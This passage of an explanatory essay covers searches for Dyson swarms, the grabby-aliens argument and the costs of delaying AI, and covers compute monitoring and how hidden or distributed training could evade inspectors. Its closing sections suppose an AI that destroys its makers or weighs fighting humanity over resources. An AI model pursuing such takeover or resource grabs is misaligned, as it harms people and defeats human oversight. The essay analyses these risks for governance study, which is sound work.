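A far larger search, Project Hephaistos, covered about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. In 2024 its astronomers picked out seven candidates, all small red stars with unexplained infrared light, and later added three weaker ones. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found in *Project Hephaistos – III* that the stars themselves are normal and lack the signs of youth that usually accompany a dusty disc.

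The extra light probably comes from distant galaxies that happen to lie almost directly behind the stars. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) found that a radio source near candidate G is a galaxy with an active black hole. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) found strong signs of background objects for candidates B and C and weaker signs for five others, but no obvious signs for D and I.

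Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope then settled the matter for D and E. *Project Hephaistos – IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. A swarm as warm as the suspected one would be so close to its star that the telescope would see a single point. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, star D supplies only about 2% of the light. Since D had also passed the archival check, I's passing it is weak evidence that I is different from D.

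The original search underestimated how often a star lines up by chance with a galaxy behind it. It applied the odds of this only to the 200,000 stars with detectable infrared light at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three alignments. But some stars were in that group only because a galaxy behind them supplied the light. Applying the same odds to all five million stars gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues consider that figure too high, because many of those galaxies would have shown up in ordinary images, but they think faint, dusty galaxies could account for every candidate.

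The search has found no confirmed swarms among five million stars. If it could detect every swarm, this would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one star in 1.7 million has one. Even then, our galaxy could contain 150,000 swarms. The real limit is weaker because the search discards many dusty stars and could miss thin or very cold swarms. Still, the result is strong evidence against a civilisation having surrounded most of the galaxy's stars.

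### Estimating speed from an empty sky

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) infer more from the lack of visible aliens. Their model has three adjustable numbers and describes "grabby" civilisations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they hold and stop expanding only when they meet each other.

If advanced life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance that it appears within a time T is proportional to T^n. Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the Earth's history and take 6 as a middle value, so doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely. Most advanced life should then appear far in the future, around stars that outlive the Sun. The researchers explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will fill the universe and leave no empty places for life to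 arise later.

Another number is how often grabby civilisations appear. They estimate it by treating today as a typical date for one to begin.

Hanson and colleagues infer the speed of alien expansion from the fact that we see no aliens. Suppose a civilisation starts a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, its light reaches us after one billion years and its settlers after two billion, so we could watch it coming for a billion years. At 99% of light speed, the settlers arrive only about ten million years after the light. If expansion were slow, most new civilisations would see huge alien regions in their sky. Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding civilisations, which they call grabby aliens, spread at more than half the speed of light, already hold 40% to 50% of the universe, and will probably meet our descendants in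 200 million to two billion years.

These figures assume that grabby civilisations exist, so they can't show that expansion is common. The model also takes expansion as given. Hanson and colleagues defend that assumption with the selection argument, and say that individual motives are "mostly irrelevant" to it. They acknowledge that alien regions might look only subtly different from empty ones, in which case we couldn't tell from the sky how fast they expand.

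If quiet civilisations sometimes turn grabby, then quiet civilisations are rare too. We should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 turn grabby. Someone optimistic about humanity's chances of expanding should therefore expect few other civilisations nearby.

### What silence implies about our own chances

Olson and Ord's *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) examines how the possibility of expanding aliens should change our estimates of v, the highest practical speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed, and q, the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand. It uses the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own existence that favours theories that imply more observers in our situation.

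This rule divides the probability of each speed v by v³. At a ninth of the speed, each expanding civilisation has filled 1/729 as much space, so 729 times as many young civilisations could have arisen without being overrun. Someone who initially thought top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed were equally likely should become 99.9% confident in the slower one.

A search that finds nothing, by contrast, favours fast expansion, because slow expanders would be easy to see. If the search would have detected a share s of the expanding civilisations whose light has reached us, the divisor becomes v³ + s(1 − v³).

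| Share the search would have detected | Confidence in the slower speed |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| All | 50% |

For Olson and Ord, a perfect search that finds nothing thus only returns people to their starting estimate, whereas Hanson and colleagues conclude from the same empty sky that expansion is fast. They differ because Hanson and colleagues compare the proportion of new civilisations that would see nothing, while Olson and Ord compare the number. Philosophers have not settled which comparison is right, and the speed estimate depends partly on the answer. Olson and Ord also leave open what share of expanding civilisations today's telescopes would have detected.

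The rule divides the probability of each value of q by that value, and searches for aliens don't change the result. Someone who thinks a 1% and a 50% chance of expanding are equally likely should become 98% confident in the lower figure. This doesn't necessarily predict extinction, because a civilisation can choose not to expand. But if q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance that a survivor expands, the rule lowers estimates of both. Olson and Ord suggest a partial test. If very fast probes turn out to be practical, their prediction of low speeds fails, and their pessimism about survival loses support.

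### Why the silence fits so many explanations

The expected number of expanding civilisations that we can see is the number of civilisations multiplied by the share that survive, the share of survivors that can expand, the share of those that do, and the share of those that we would notice. An empty sky is evidence only about this product. If ten million civilisations each had a one in 100 million chance of visibly expanding, the expected number would be 0.1. It would also be 0.1 if we expected only 0.1 other civilisations to exist and every one visibly expanded. In both cases, the chance of an empty sky is about 90%.

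Other evidence can make some explanations for the lack of visible aliens less plausible. A technical barrier would have to stop every species, and Armstrong and Sandberg see no theoretical reason for one. If extinction is the explanation, nearly every species would have to die out before its first launch. The hypothesis that aliens are waiting for a colder universe depends on disputed physics and still requires them to leave the stars shining. Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the absence of a visible frontier doesn't rule out quiet expansion by machines, and Armstrong and Sandberg think that colonizing the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

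The lack of visible aliens is evidence against the combined claim that civilisations like ours are common and that most of them produce AI that expands visibly. It doesn't show which part is wrong. If civilisations are extremely rare, we could see no aliens even if our own AI systems were almost certain to expand. AI destroying its makers wouldn't by itself explain the lack of visible aliens, because the AI could expand in their place and would be just as easy to see.

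## What the limits mean for strategy

We can't infer what our own AI systems will want from the absence of visible alien civilizations or from a theorem about possible goals, so strategic advice that depends on forecasting their behaviour is uncertain. Some advice instead rests on a physical limit and a view about what matters, so it holds whether future AI systems want a great deal or nothing at all.

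### The cost of waiting

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recommended that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Any delay reduces how much of the universe we can reach, because about one part in five billion of the reachable universe passes out of range each year. A 90-day wait would lose about 5 × 10^-11 of it, or roughly one galaxy in 20 billion.

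Ord finds that a year's delay would offset this loss if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or raised the chance of ever launching them by that much. The proportions are nearly the same for any travel speed above about 2% of light speed. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore sees no need for a "grand strategy of haste".

The waiting period would apply to each new model, so the delays would add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a model of how AI speeds up AI research. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The delays stayed this short because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. At the same ratio, a 90-day wait would cause a delay of about 190 days, which would put 10^-10 of the reachable universe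 out of reach. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain an extra year or two, and a two-year delay would put 4 × 10^-10 out of reach.

The same losses look enormous when measured in lives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, has 10^13 stars, that computers around each star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating one human mind takes 10^17 operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 lives at a time, so each second of delay loses more than 10^28 potential lives. If people stayed biological, with ten billion living around each star, the loss would still exceed ten trillion lives a second.

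Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because a civilisation that dies out first loses all of those lives. He estimates that cutting existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million. Ord's rate of loss gives 50 million years. The difference hardly matters when the delays under discussion last months or years.

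The conclusion depends on premises about value. It assumes that welfare adds up, so that twice as many good lives are worth about twice as much. It also assumes that a good life in a billion years is worth nearly as much as one today, and that it is a loss when people who could have existed never do. Bostrom notes that the first premise can be weaker, because it is enough if a significant part of what matters adds up in this way.

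Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year loses 0.25% of its value in a 90-day delay, about 50 million times the loss from galaxies receding out of reach. For that person, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth only about one year of delay.

Investment returns are a common reason to value a dollar now above a dollar later, but this reason fails over very long periods. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that such returns can't last. In 100,000 years, settlers could not get beyond our galaxy and its near neighbours. Even if they turned the galaxy's entire mass into people who each produced a million dollars a year, today's investments would have averaged only 0.08% a year. In the long run, the volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so steady percentage growth must end. A discount rate based on investment returns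 should therefore fall towards zero, though this argument doesn't apply to discounting out of simple impatience.

### If only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, or 15 million in 90 days, and a superintelligent AI might have found ways to save many of them. Bostrom supposes that it could cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for about 1,400 more years on average, instead of 40. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone, launching it now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it when

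(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The same arithmetic would approve killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, since that averages 42 years per person. Most people would reject that trade, so expected years of life must leave out something important. In replies to comments on the forum version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the approach as perhaps one component of a more complex ethical view. He also agrees that people who want their children to have happy lives have a reason to wait longer.

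Acting later is usually an option, so the more useful question is how long a delay is worth accepting. The table assumes that a good outcome is otherwise nearly certain. If the chance of a good outcome were 50%, each delay in the last column would double.

| Who or what counts | Loss from a 90-day delay | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could ever live, equally | 0.000000005% | 50 million years |
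| The same, discounted by 1% a year | 0.25% | 1 year |
| People now alive, at today's number of deaths | 0.2% | 16 months |
| People now alive, at the death rate in Bostrom's model | 0.6% | 5 months |

The last two rows differ because everyone in Bostrom's model has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, about three times the actual world death rate. This makes waiting look worse than it is.

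In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best delay is at most a few years, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety research reduces it slowly. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system that could be launched, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly up to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pausing briefly once a very capable system exists is therefore good advice whether or not future people count. Slowing down years earlier is much harder to justify if only people now alive count. Bostrom also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

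### Ceilings are too far away to protect us

Physical limits would keep AI safe only if one of them lay between today's systems and dangerous ones. But the limit set by sunlight is 23 orders of magnitude above today's AI data centres. A single 100-megawatt site already draws as much power as five million brains, so physics would allow it to do as much thinking as the people of a large city.

A finished AI model also needs far less hardware than its training did. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model whose training takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can then run on a cluster of only a few. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett who wrote about wages.)

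Physical limits protect a few specific things, such as 256-bit keys from exhaustive search, but no known limit prevents an AI from designing a weapon or breaking into a company's network. If people want AI to stay far below the physical limits, they will have to agree on a lower limit and have a way to check that others keep to it.

### Watching chips, power and heat

Large-scale computing needs chips and electricity, and nearly all the electricity becomes heat, whether the computers are used to cure diseases or design weapons. Inspectors can therefore look for large-scale computing without knowing anyone's intentions.

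*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Known data centres are manageable too, since inspectors could cut off a site's power if every other safeguard failed.

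Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, while smaller companies and unknown buyers hold the remaining 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which would be enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000 chips.

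The difficulty of finding a cluster depends on its size, here measured in chips equivalent to NVIDIA's H100.

| Chips | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 megawatts | A very large cooling plant, which is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
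| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A cluster of 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have them. In one researcher's test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt boundary rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

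Electricity records are less distinctive, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power day and night. A government could also avoid the grid. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate over a hundred megawatts, about what 100,000 H100s use. The chips would still give off heat, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining infrared images with inspections and with records from companies that supply data centres. Inspectors could also ask whether a declared use is plausible. A major AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, for example, might be hiding something.

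### Why monitoring gets harder

Monitoring works best while training dangerous AI takes huge numbers of chips, and no law of physics requires that to continue. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training some dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, 1,000 chips could train it in the same time after about four years at the slower rate, or 13 months at the faster one. The computing chips do per watt also rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the power and heat would fall even faster than the number of chips.

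Human learning suggests how little computation training might need. Forethought estimates that a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP while a person grows up, which a thousand H100s running at full speed could do in 12 days. If someone found a training method as efficient as human learning, they could use it in a building that looks like a supermarket from above. Its computation would be close to the limit in the strictest treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Other proposals set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27.

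Developers can spread one training run over many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have used sites on different continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters, and warns that within a decade the largest training runs might no longer be physically detectable. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say distributed runs would also be harder to shut down, though they think export controls on chips would still help.

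Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Governments might also have to restrict research on better algorithms, because limiting computing may not stop that research. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), only very tight caps on computing would slow it dramatically.

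Once someone has trained a dangerous model, control becomes much harder. The leading openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so no government could prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they never decide to restrain AI.

### Rivals and the case for speed

If everyone waits 90 days, they lose access to only 5 × 10^-11 of the reachable universe. A developer that waits alone also loses ground to its rivals. If each side's computing doubles every year, a rival that keeps going gains 19% in 90 days. Solar collectors would double in area every eight or nine months on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, so in a race to build them the rival would gain about 27%.

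Physical limits can make a lead permanent. There is only one Sun, and whoever first surrounds it with solar collectors could leave very little light for anyone else. A lead in resources can also decide Sandberg's race between the stars. Being first is decisive only if the leader wants to keep others out and nobody can stop it, but a government that distrusts its rival might reasonably fear that both conditions hold.

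Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow down without stopping. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". How much this concern matters depends on how much worse a rival's victory would be. Suppose a country expects that waiting 90 days while its rival continues would raise the rival's chance of winning by two percentage points, and thinks a future led by the rival would be half as good as one it led itself. Waiting then loses 1% of the future's expected value, 200 million times the loss from receding galaxies. It is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than about one percentage point.

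How long a delay is safe also depends on the size of the lead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he thinks America should resume as slowly as it can without losing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. The two views are compatible if America's lead allows months of caution but not years.

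A country that rushed to build advanced AI first and lost control of it would not get the future it wanted, and its rival might not either. How likely this is depends on the AI's goals and how well people can control it. The case for speed treats building advanced AI first as winning, so it has to make assumptions about those goals.

If rivals could verify that everyone was waiting, they would again lose almost nothing by delaying. After a century of waiting, 99.999998% of the reachable universe would still be reachable, but a single year of better algorithms could make some dangerous training runs too small for inspectors to detect. So if anything is urgent, it is starting to track chips.

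### Finite value and room for compromise

Rivals would have less reason to race if each could get most of what it wanted from a share of the resources. Sandberg and Manheim argue that the amount of value anyone can create is finite. By their estimate, the region we could reach within 100,000 years can store at most 10^134 bits. It therefore has a finite number of possible states, so the best can be only a finite number of steps better than the worst. Value is also finite under theories that add up the welfare of individuals, because only a finite number of individuals can exist.

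Some people think certain goods are infinitely better than others, so that no number of bananas could make up for a death. In a finite world, ordinary numbers can represent even this preference. If the world can hold at most nine units of each of three goods, we can give them 1, 10 and 100 points per unit. One unit of the best good is then worth more than all the units of the other two, which total at most 99 points.

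This limit depends on current physics being right. A commenter on the forum post *The upper limit of value* thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that physics is wrong in a way that allows infinite value, and even a 0.1% chance of infinite value has infinite expected value. Sandberg and Manheim accept that they can't rule this out, but reply that new theories in physics have tended to add limits rather than remove them. The commenter's reasoning also has the awkward consequence that no finite gain or loss could matter next to an infinite one.

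A finite limit may still be enormous, so it doesn't mean that anyone will have enough. Whether a share can satisfy someone depends on their goals. Bostrom observed in 2003 that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But he thought advanced technology might give people new ways to turn resources into well-being, such as much longer lives and greater mental powers.

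If humanity would be content with one galaxy, an AI that valued all 20 billion equally would lose one 20-billionth of what it wanted by leaving us ours. It should accept that loss if fighting us would add more than a one in 20 billion chance of losing everything. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would reduce a Dyson swarm's power by about one two-billionth. Different goals can also be compatible. An agent that cares only about its home planet could leave the most distant galaxies to others and lose nothing. Sandberg and Manheim quote the philosopher William MacAskill, who says "the universe is a big place" and imagines a civilisation in which one part pursues art and flourishing while others pursue pure bliss.

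But even a small compromise means giving something up, and an AI that cared nothing for us and had nothing to fear from us would have no reason to give up even one galaxy in 20 billion. Compromise would also take a far larger share of its resources at the start, when it might have only the Earth's power stations and chip factories to work with. If building its own elsewhere took ten extra years, a patient AI would lose about 2 × 10^-9 of the reachable universe, but an AI that wanted results this year would lose most of what it could hope for.

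Abundance also can't settle every conflict. If one side wants to create minds that suffer and the other wants no suffering anywhere, giving each side half of the galaxies still leaves ten billion galaxies where the first side can create those minds.
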